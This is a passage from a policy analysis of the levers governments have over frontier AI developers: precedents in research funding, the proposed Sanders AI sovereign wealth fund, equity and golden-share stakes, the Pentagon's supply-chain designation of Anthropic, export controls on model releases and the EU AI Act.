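That control came from export law. In 2018 the Dutch government granted ASML a licence to ship one of its extreme-ultraviolet machines to a Chinese chipmaker. After months of American lobbying, it let the licence lapse in 2019 before ASML had shipped the machine. American officials had reportedly looked for a way to block the sale directly. US export rules can cover a foreign product if American parts make up more than a certain share of its value, usually 25 percent, and the machine apparently fell below that. Officials would hardly have needed that rule if the laboratories' earlier work had given Washington a right over the machines. If the reported figures are right, ASML's 55 percent promise had also lapsed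 by then, or had never applied to every machine.

| | Terms tied to the laboratories | Export limits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreement to let ASML join the research | Dutch and American export law |
| Content | American manufacturing, research and suppliers | Who may buy the machines |
| Depends on who funded the research | No, on who owned the laboratories | No |
| Could cover a company that never joined | No | Yes |

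The collaboration of the 1990s may still have contributed a little to the influence American officials have over ASML today. They have that influence because ASML buys important parts in the United States and has owned Cymer, the San Diego company that makes its light sources, since 2013. I-Connect007 describes a later agreement under which ASML used Lawrence Livermore's expertise in lasers and plasma physics to improve its light sources. The Energy Department could ask for new terms in an agreement like that, though ASML would be free to do without the laboratory's help.

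### Atomic energy

The American government took more control of atomic energy than it has of any other civilian technology. It had also paid for almost all of the development, spending about $2 billion on the wartime project that built the atomic bomb. Atomic energy therefore looks like the best evidence that paying for a technology gives the government a right to control it.

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and called for government control over the production, ownership and use of fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear reaction. The commission took over the wartime factories and laboratories, along with thousands of staff. According to the Nuclear Museum, one commissioner thought Congress had never given a peacetime agency such sweeping authority.

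The details of the Act count against the idea that this control came from the wartime spending. Congress made all fissionable material in the country the commission's property, including any that others might produce later, regardless of who paid to produce it, and promised fair compensation to private owners. The secrecy rules covered information about making atomic weapons no matter who had discovered it, so on paper they bound a physicist working at home without a government grant. Lawyers have doubted whether the Constitution allows that, but no one has defended the rule by arguing that the public paid for the physicist's ideas.

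Complete state control ended in 1954, when a new Act replaced the first one. One reason for the change, according to EBSCO, was that private industry could not build reactors while so much of the technology was secret. The new law let companies own and run reactors if they obtained a licence from the commission. The government still owned the nuclear fuel and leased it to them until Congress allowed private ownership of the fuel in 1964.

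Early nuclear power plants needed a federal licence to operate regardless of how they were funded. Private companies paid for the Dresden plant in Illinois, while the Yankee plant in Massachusetts received research help from the Atomic Energy Commission. Both began generating power in 1960 under federal licences.

NRC's *History* recounts that the 1954 Act made the commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety, and that the commission's regulation soon became controversial. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave reactor licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which still does it. By then the government had given up its monopolies on reactors and fuel, but it kept the safety rules. Control over safety therefore did not require state ownership, or even past state funding.

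### What gave each rule its force

| Case | What the public paid for | What carried the rule | Whom it bound | Who escaped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic engineering guidelines, 1976 | Biological research | Conditions in current NIH grants | Institutions that take NIH money for such work | Companies and private laboratories | Still in force |
| Drug-price clause, 1989 | Work by NIH scientists | Terms in licences and research agreements | Companies that signed | The maker of AZT, and companies that refused | The NIH withdrew it in 1995 |
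| Internet root directory | Early development and name registration | A contract and a cooperative agreement | ICANN and Verisign | Some root server operators | Root oversight ended in 2016, and the .com terms continue |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | The laboratories and some early research | A research agreement and, separately, export law | ASML and other participants; exporters | Companies outside the research, but not outside export law | The joint research finished, and the export limits continue |
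| Atomic energy, 1946 | The wartime bomb project | Statute, then licences | Everyone under American jurisdiction | Producers abroad | State monopolies ended, and licensing continues |

Burroughs Wellcome benefited from public research on AZT but did not have to follow the funder's rules, because no current agreement or statute required it to. The same is true of a biotechnology company that uses published NIH research without taking NIH money. The owners of the Dresden reactor took no public money but had to comply with a statute. In all five cases, the rule had the same scope as the contract or law behind it.

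Lithography fits the comparison worst, because industry paid for the main development work and the most important restrictions came from another body of law. The drug-price clause fits the funding argument's reasoning better but fits its aim poorly, since a high price is not a safety risk. Atomic energy differs from AI because fissionable material is scarce and hard to produce, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another.

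Past spending did matter indirectly, because it left the government holding something that others needed: the NSF's agreement with Network Solutions, the national laboratories, or the wartime uranium plants. The government could then set terms for access or, for atomic energy, write a law while it held a near monopoly. The NIH had less leverage when it offered companies its scientists' help, because a company like Merck could do without that help.

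Public funding of AI research left the government with much less control of this kind, because researchers published their ideas. The government does own large computers, though developers own far more, and the nuclear laboratories hold classified knowledge about weapons. That knowledge may be the strongest example, because developers need it to test whether their models could help someone build a nuclear weapon and can't easily get it elsewhere.

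## Public ownership stakes in AI companies

Owning shares would give the government legal rights within an AI company, which its past research grants did not. A single holding could provide both a share of the profits and a say in the company's decisions, but a company can separate dividends from voting rights, and the terms attached to the shares often matter more than the size of the holding.

### What turns shares into control

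Shareholders elect a company's directors but cannot normally give orders to its managers, so a shareholder who wants a model tested before launch needs directors who will insist on it.

A shareholder's voting power can differ from its ownership stake. A company can issue one class of shares with ten votes each and another with one vote or none, and it can give a class the right to choose directors. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, but the foundation appoints the directors. In 2023 Anthropic gave an independent trust a class of shares that can elect a majority of the company's board. An investor could buy many ordinary shares in either company without getting to choose who runs it.

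A golden share lets its holder veto specified company decisions, such as moving the headquarters, while owning almost none of the company. The holder cannot use it to make the company do anything, and may receive no dividends.

### How the Sanders bill would work

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in June 2026. It would tax every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. That includes companies that sell data-centre capacity, AI chips or advanced robots, and companies that develop or sell models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. A start-up that trained a dangerous model but sold very little would owe nothing.

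Companies would pay in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of all their shares. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the plan, points out that a company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, not 50 million. Existing owners would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company.

Sanders calls the tax one-time, but a company that issued more shares later, for example to pay its staff, would owe the Treasury a matching number. A company that paid too little would owe enough to bring the Treasury's holding to 60 percent. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from AI, although large corporate separations usually take a year or more.

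Under the bill, the Treasury would receive the same proportion of every class of shares. Suppose a founder holds 10 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors hold 90 million shares with one vote each. The founder has 53 percent of the votes. Someone who bought half of the one-vote shares would get only 24 percent of the votes. With half of every class, the Treasury would get 50 percent, and the founder's share would fall to 26 percent.

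At OpenAI, this rule could produce a stalemate. If the foundation's power to appoint directors belongs to a class of shares, the Treasury would hold as many shares of that class as the foundation, and the bill has no rule for breaking a tie.

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the shares and cast the votes. The president would nominate its seven members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as its votes allowed, and would publish its voting record at least every quarter.

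Company law normally requires directors to serve the company and its shareholders, so a director who delayed a profitable launch for the public's sake might face a lawsuit. The bill would protect the fund's representatives from such lawsuits when they pursue its five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank these goals, so commissioners could put jobs or profits ahead of testing.

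The bill is less convincing as a way to pay the public. Sanders's office estimates in its summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Those payments would take about $350 billion a year, or 5 percent of the fund. The fund would start with only shares, and the bill would not force it to sell them to make the payments. To supply $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year, half of it to their other shareholders. Lichtenberg cites OpenAI documents that project a $14 billion loss for 2026, and companies that lose money rarely pay dividends.

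### What 50 percent and 5 percent could do about a risky model

Suppose a developer with 100 million ordinary shares, one vote each, plans to release a model before outside evaluators finish testing it. Under the Sanders bill, the commission would hold another 100 million shares. If the owners of 80 percent of the other shares voted in a board election, all against the commission, it would still win by 100 million votes to 80 million. The directors it elected could then delay the launch, require outside tests for every model and dismiss a chief executive who refused.

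The commission would not have that power on its first day. A product launch doesn't need a shareholder vote, so until the commission's directors controlled the board, it could only object. If every other shareholder voted against its candidates, the election would be a tie and the existing directors would normally stay.

For a 5 percent stake, the developer would issue about 5.3 million new shares. With the same turnout, the government would cast about 6 percent of the votes, which might decide a close vote but would give it no more power than any other investor with the same stake.

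| Government aim | 5 percent of ordinary shares | 50 percent under the Sanders bill | Golden share written for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a launch | Can only ask | Yes, once its directors control the board | Yes, if launches are on the list |
| Require outside testing | Can propose it | Yes, through the board | Indirectly, by refusing consent to untested launches |
| Block a merger | Only if the vote is close | Yes | Yes, if mergers are on the list |
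| Replace the chief executive | No | Yes, through the board | No |
| See unpublished test results | Limited rights to inspect records | Yes, through its directors | Only if the terms include it |
| Hold rival developers to one standard | No | Doubtful | Yes, if each of them issued such a share |

The last row is marked "doubtful" because a clause bars the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinates the competitive conduct of rival companies. The clause protects competition, but a company could argue that a common testing standard is coordination because it could delay several launches at once. Sanders said in his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, that Americans must be able to slow AI down. The commission could slow one developer much more easily than the whole industry, and the other developers might take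 its customers. An ordinary safety law avoids this problem by binding all of them.

### What Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

On 5 June 2026, days after Sanders announced his plan, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. He also talked about sending company dividends to Americans, according to The Next Web. His reported remarks did not mention votes or testing.

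Sam Altman pitched the idea of a public stake to the Trump administration in early 2025, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Fortune (2026) reported that discussions in June centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily. In July, OpenAI offered the government a 5 percent stake, which The Irish Times (2026) reported was the subject of early talks. Moon (2026) reported that Altman wanted other leading developers to give the same share.

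According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), the shares might have gone into Trump accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. The deal would probably have needed an act of Congress. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the deal looked more like a political move than a way to benefit the public.

Anthropic has also written in favour of public funds that own stakes in AI. The Sanders bill quotes the company as wanting such a fund to "shape the sector's behavior", which is closer to a claim to control than anything in OpenAI's proposal. But in June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as "sitting it out" while OpenAI promoted donated shares. The bill's findings list both companies and Elon Musk as supporters of an AI wealth fund. This overstates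 their support, since the quotation from Musk is about government cheques and neither company asked for a compulsory tax of half its shares.

By early December 2026 the OpenAI talks did not appear to have produced a deal, and Trump had not published a plan. The Sanders bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, as Roll Call (2026) noted in June, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders is set to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), he plans to reintroduce a separate bill in January that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

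The chairmanship would let Sanders hold hearings, but tax bills have to start in the House and go through other committees. Trump could also veto the bill.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) lists Abdul El-Sayed as Michigan's senator-elect. El-Sayed's platform, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), supports the Sanders fund and seeks more direct control by having the public appoint or elect just over half of each frontier developer's board. Under that rule, the government could direct a developer's safety policy even if it owned no shares.

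### The stakes in Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the US government converted Intel's chip subsidies into shares at $20.47 each and received 9.9 percent of the company, according to Tom's Hardware. Intel described the government as a passive owner, with no board seat or special right to information. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it has less say than an ordinary investor with the same holding, who can vote against the board.

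The deal also shows that a government can give up conditions to get a return. Intel had received $2.2 billion in earlier grants, and as part of the conversion the government dropped terms that let officials recover money or share in profits. It kept one financial incentive that affects Intel's conduct, an option to buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel stops owning a majority of its chip-manufacturing business.

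The government had influence over Intel before it owned any shares. Two weeks before the deal, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, then relented after meeting him.

When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel for about $15 billion in June 2025, the US government received, for free, a single golden share that lets it veto some company decisions. Without the president's consent, US Steel may not move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, shift production or jobs abroad, cut its promised investments or close certain plants early. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its works in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly threatened to use the veto.

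A golden share in a frontier developer could require government consent before the company released a model that had failed agreed tests or moved its weights to another country. That would be much closer to a safety term than the government's 9.9 percent stake in Intel is. But the government got its golden share in US Steel because it could block the company's sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds. It would need comparable leverage over an AI company.

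The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated in June that the administration held stakes in roughly 20 companies, some through golden shares, as Lichtenberg reports. An AI deal could borrow terms from any of these stakes, so the number of shares would be a poor measure of how much control the government had gained.

### Whether an owner would regulate less strictly

Bruce Schneier, the security technologist who proposed separating public money from public influence over AI, warns that a government that profits from a company may regulate it less strictly. Axios made a similar point about the 5 percent offer, which would give the government a financial interest in its decisions about whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

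The government already has a financial interest in company profits through the 21 percent federal corporate tax. A 5 percent stake, applied to what remains after tax, would raise its share slightly, to about 25 cents of each dollar of profit. A 50 percent stake would raise it much more, to about 60 cents.

Comparing ownership stakes with tax leaves out favouritism. If a safety rule moves customers from OpenAI to Google, the Treasury collects roughly the same tax, but a government that owned shares only in OpenAI would lose money. Equal stakes in every developer would remove the reason to prefer one company, but the government would still have a financial reason to regulate them all leniently.

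The stake may appeal to the companies for this reason. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) adds that a large public stake would give the government a reason to keep the companies from failing.

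The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still use other money. Voters who received $1,000 a year from AI profits might well demand a rescue, or oppose a testing rule that threatened the payments. Separating ownership from regulation would help. Congress made a similar separation for nuclear power when it took licensing away from the agency that promoted reactors. The fund's commission would sit in the Treasury, which does not test AI models, but the president would appoint the commissioners and also appoints the heads of the agencies that do the testing.

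### Whether taking shares without payment is constitutional

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Sanders calls his transfer a tax, and courts rarely treat taxes as takings. But companies could pay this one only in shares. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government took property when it made raisin growers reserve part of their crop for it, 47 percent in one year, with no guarantee of payment.

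Supporters of the bill could reply that no shareholder would lose any shares, because the company would issue new ones. A court might find that unconvincing if the new shares halved every existing owner's stake. Opponents could also argue that the levy is a direct tax on property, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. It is uncertain how a court would classify a tax paid in a company's own shares.

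The government could avoid the takings problem by paying for its stake. At Sanders's valuation, that would cost $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year. A gift of 5 percent would also avoid the problem if it were voluntary, but that is harder to claim when the company is waiting for officials to let it release a model.

### Control that changes hands

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said nationalising AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could lead to a Chinese-style social credit system. His fear is reasonable if the government holds a majority stake, because it could use its control of the board to order more testing, but also to make a model favour the president.

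Sanders tries to prevent this by giving commissioners five-year terms, allowing no more than four from one party, and letting the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. These protections may not hold, because in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several commissions with similar protections while their lawsuits continued.

The nominations are also less bipartisan than Sanders's office suggests. The president would choose four commissioners from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. One party will control both leadership posts in 2027, and the bill asks those leaders only to consult members of the other party, and only on five of the seven seats.

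The US Steel share is even more personal, because its terms give the vetoes to Trump by name while he is president and then to the Treasury and Commerce departments. Intel's passive stake avoids most of this danger, but only because the government gave up the votes it would need to set safety terms. A narrow golden share is probably the best compromise, since a president who could veto only the launch of models that failed a published test would have little room to interfere with their answers to users.

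### How much rests on research funding

None of the proposals for AI companies cites past research grants as a reason for public ownership. The findings in the Sanders bill and his article mention scientific research but not who paid for it. El-Sayed's platform refers to "our data and our labor". Altman and Trump talk about sharing future gains, and neither presents the shares as repayment for work that DARPA or the NSF supported.

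Intel comes closest, because the government's stake came from public money, but that money was a current subsidy, not a past research grant.

A stake based on research funding would also differ from the one Sanders proposes, because its size would depend on how much the government estimated each company had gained from publicly funded work. His bill would take half of both a developer that trains language models and a company that only rents out data-centre space. The developer relies heavily on backpropagation and attention, while the data-centre company relies on them indirectly, through its customers.

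## The leverage governments hold over AI developers today

Governments can put pressure on frontier developers without owning shares in them. They buy AI models, restrict exports and regulate what companies may sell. They also own land, computers and data that developers want, and they pay for university research. A developer loses far more by refusing a government in some of these areas than in others, and most of these powers are unrelated to past research funding.

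### Buying AI

A government, like any large customer, can insist on terms before it buys, and a company that refuses them loses the sale. In the United States, this authority comes from federal contract law and the money Congress provides each year.

The U.S. government has already set some safety terms through purchasing. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new version of Anthropic's Claude model supplied for military systems before approving it for operations. These tests cover only the version the government receives, so Anthropic could still sell the public a model that the Pentagon had turned down.

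In the best-known dispute over AI purchasing, the government wanted to remove restrictions that the developer wanted to keep. Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

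In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. From then on, the department was using its purchasing to remove the limits that developers across the industry set on the use of their AI.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradict each other, since one treats Anthropic as a danger to the military and the other as essential to it.

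Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Several agencies cut off access to Claude that day or within the following week.

Trump and Hegseth argued from democratic authority, and neither mentioned research funding. Trump wrote that decisions about fighting wars belong to the commander-in-chief, and Hegseth wrote that they do not belong to unelected tech executives.

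### Why the label could cost more than the contract

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter if spread evenly. That is about 0.15 percent of the $17 billion the company took in during the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon may also spend far less than the ceiling, as the much smaller listed value of OpenAI's similar agreement suggests. A company of Anthropic's size could easily give up the sale.

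The supply-chain label costs Anthropic more because it affects the company's other customers. The military buys much of its technology through contractors, and some of them build Claude into their products. A contractor that keeps Claude in those products could lose its military work. Some may decide that running separate AI systems for the Pentagon and their other customers is too much trouble, and drop Claude altogether.

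Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its military-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss of $3 billion would be fifteen times the contract ceiling. The government offered no evidence against the estimate, but it is Anthropic's own forecast, made in its lawsuit, and it covers the bans on all federal and contractor business as well as the label. The estimate was never fully tested because a judge suspended the measures after a month.

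There were early signs of the effect, though. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year replaced Claude with a rival model on a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military.

The government's lawyers described the label much more narrowly than Hegseth had. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, they told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

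Customers may not rely on those assurances. After a court upheld a version of the label in September, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widened the meaning of "supply chain risk" and left contractors less certain where they stood. That uncertainty adds to the government's leverage, since cautious contractors may drop more of Anthropic's products than the law requires.

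### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon relied on two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers sensitive military systems, and section 4713 of Title 41 comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) treats them as separate powers, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising the government in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a military system. Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once the military has it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation,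 the official who had written the case for it emailed the company about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and she did not order it to buy anything. In her reading, though, it could not use a security law to punish a supplier for its opinions.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, as Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply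 chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority reasoned that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law described.

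Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling protects the company from the government-wide ban and from Hegseth's ban on its other business with contractors.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely. Morse points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they show that the September ruling may not last.

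If the ruling lasts, developers will have good reason not to put their own limits into military contracts. But a different administration could use the same law to improve safety. For example, if a developer guarded its model weights so badly that a foreign spy could alter them, a defence secretary could exclude the company until it fixed the problem. Such poor security would fit the idea of a supply-chain risk better than Anthropic's restrictions do.

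The government's need for good models also limits its leverage as a buyer. In April, weeks after Trump said the government would never deal with Anthropic again, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos, the company's new model for finding security flaws.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, but President Biden had used it to set a safety term in 2023, when he ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results and security measures to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act covers companies whether or not they have received public money, and a president could try to use it to demand test results or to remove a developer's limits on how its models are used.

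### Export controls and the release of models

The government also gained influence over when developers release their models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the result as a de facto licensing system that no law created. Conner lists what outsiders still do not know about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments.

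The leverage that has legal force comes from export law. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. Wilful violators can face up to 20 years in prison, and a company can lose its right to export.

On 12 June 2026 the department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans, until 1 July, presumably because it could not reliably tell which customers were foreign.

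Developers would take such an order seriously because it could cost them a lot of revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day. If losing its two best models cut sales by just a tenth, it would lose roughly $350 million in nineteen days, well above the ceiling on its Pentagon contract. Customers who moved to a rival might also not come back.

The order could punish a release but gave developers little guidance on how to make one safer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the order, and that the decision involved no formal testing or agreed threshold. The article also argues that export law was not designed for this. A developer that wanted to avoid the same treatment would not have known which test to pass.

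On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, though it said it would have preferred a general launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July. Because OpenAI waited those twelve days without a published order compelling it to, the episode is better evidence of a de facto licence than the order against Anthropic.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which Conner also wrote, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. That seems plausible, but OpenAI may also have wanted the government's goodwill or its help with testing. The think tank generally opposes the administration, though it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Transformer started from a different position but reached a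 similar view, calling the system the worst version of a licensing regime.

The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The order says that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Just Security points out that it could not lawfully have done so, because it cites no statute allowing such a licence and Congress has not passed one. A developer that ignored the framework would break no law, but officials could still use export controls.

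Voluntary testing also predates the framework. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine their models before release since 2024. On that view, the framework could simply extend a cooperative practice. The best test would be whether a developer that declined a request could still release its model on time without repercussions.

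The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it, which makes it hard to judge. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

It is unclear what brings a model under review. An article in Tech Policy Press warns against relying only on the amount of computing used in training. A developer can stay under a computing limit by using more efficient methods, or add dangerous abilities later with little extra computing. The article recommends using the limit only to select models for closer testing, and updating the criteria as the technology changes.

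A secret system is also vulnerable in court. If judges treat a model's answers as protected speech, a rule requiring official permission before release would need clear standards, quick decisions and a way to appeal. Other challenges are harder under export law, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies. A developer could still argue that an order violated the Constitution, but it might have to obey the order during the case.

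Export controls also do little about models whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, including advanced Chinese ones such as Kimi K3. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because running a very large model requires them.

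As with the Dutch chip machines, the government's power depends on the technology and on who would receive it, not on past funding.

### Access to the European market

The European Union has the most complete set of safety terms. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

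Every developer has to document its model and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exceptions for open models. Stricter duties apply to models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, the same threshold as in the Sanders bill. The developer of such a model must:

- test it, including by trying to make it misbehave
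- assess and reduce serious risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack

If the Commission suspects a problem, it can demand documents and test the model. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw it.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned $17 billion every quarter for a year, or $68 billion in total, the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion. If the company thought skipping a round of tests would probably bring a fine near that maximum, the tests would be worth paying for even if they cost $500 million.

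The Commission has also endorsed a voluntary code of practice that spells out how developers can meet these duties. Under the code, a developer has two days to make a first report after learning that its model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act.

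A company that finds the rules too burdensome can keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. This prevents Europeans from using the model directly but doesn't protect them from a cyberattack that someone carries out with it elsewhere. Leaving the European market would be expensive for a developer with many customers there.

The Act exempts military uses, so it would not have settled the dispute over autonomous weapons. It also generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it covers models that a company uses only internally. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

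A developer's duties under the EU AI Act don't depend on who paid for the research behind its model. The French developer Mistral has had investment from a state-owned bank and OpenAI has had no such investment from Europe, yet both have the same duties. Germany's research agency supported work on long short-term memory, but that doesn't give Germany more say over AI.

California used a similar power on a smaller scale in September 2025, when it passed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a negligible amount for a leading developer.

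### Federal land, power, computing and data

A government can also set terms for the use of its property. The US government owns large sites with room for data centres, some already connected to high-capacity power lines, and the Energy Department's national laboratories have supercomputers and scientific data. The laws on leasing federal land and running the laboratories give the government authority to set terms, and a developer agrees to them when it signs a contract.

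President Biden's January 2025 executive order on AI infrastructure required the Defense and Energy Departments to each find at least three sites on federal land for data centres capable of training frontier models. Developers would pay to build and run the data centres. In return for the land, they would have to evaluate the national-security risks of models they developed there, meet standards for protecting the site and its equipment, and match their electricity use with clean power. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any developer had trained a model under those terms.

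The Genesis Mission is the Trump administration's main programme for sharing the national laboratories' resources with AI companies. Trump launched it in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. A month later the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

| | Biden's infrastructure order | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
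| What the developer can get | Leases on federal land | Work with the laboratories, their computers and their data |
| Testing | Evaluate national-security risks of models developed on the site | No similar duty in the order that launched it |
| Security | Standards for the site and its equipment | Vetting and security rules for outsiders who use federal data and computers |
| Status | Revoked in July 2025 | Launched in November 2025 |

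Biden's conditions applied to any model a developer trained on federal land, including one it planned to sell to the public. The Genesis rules mainly protect the government's own data and computers, so a company could follow them and still release an untested model elsewhere. In many Genesis projects, developers also supply AI to the laboratories, so the Energy Department is partly a customer.

Federal land gives the government only moderate leverage, because technology companies already build nearly all their data centres elsewhere. A developer that rejected Biden's terms could have built on private land. Refusing would hurt a developer most where electricity was scarce and a federal site could provide power sooner, because a delay of even a few months can matter when rivals are training new models.

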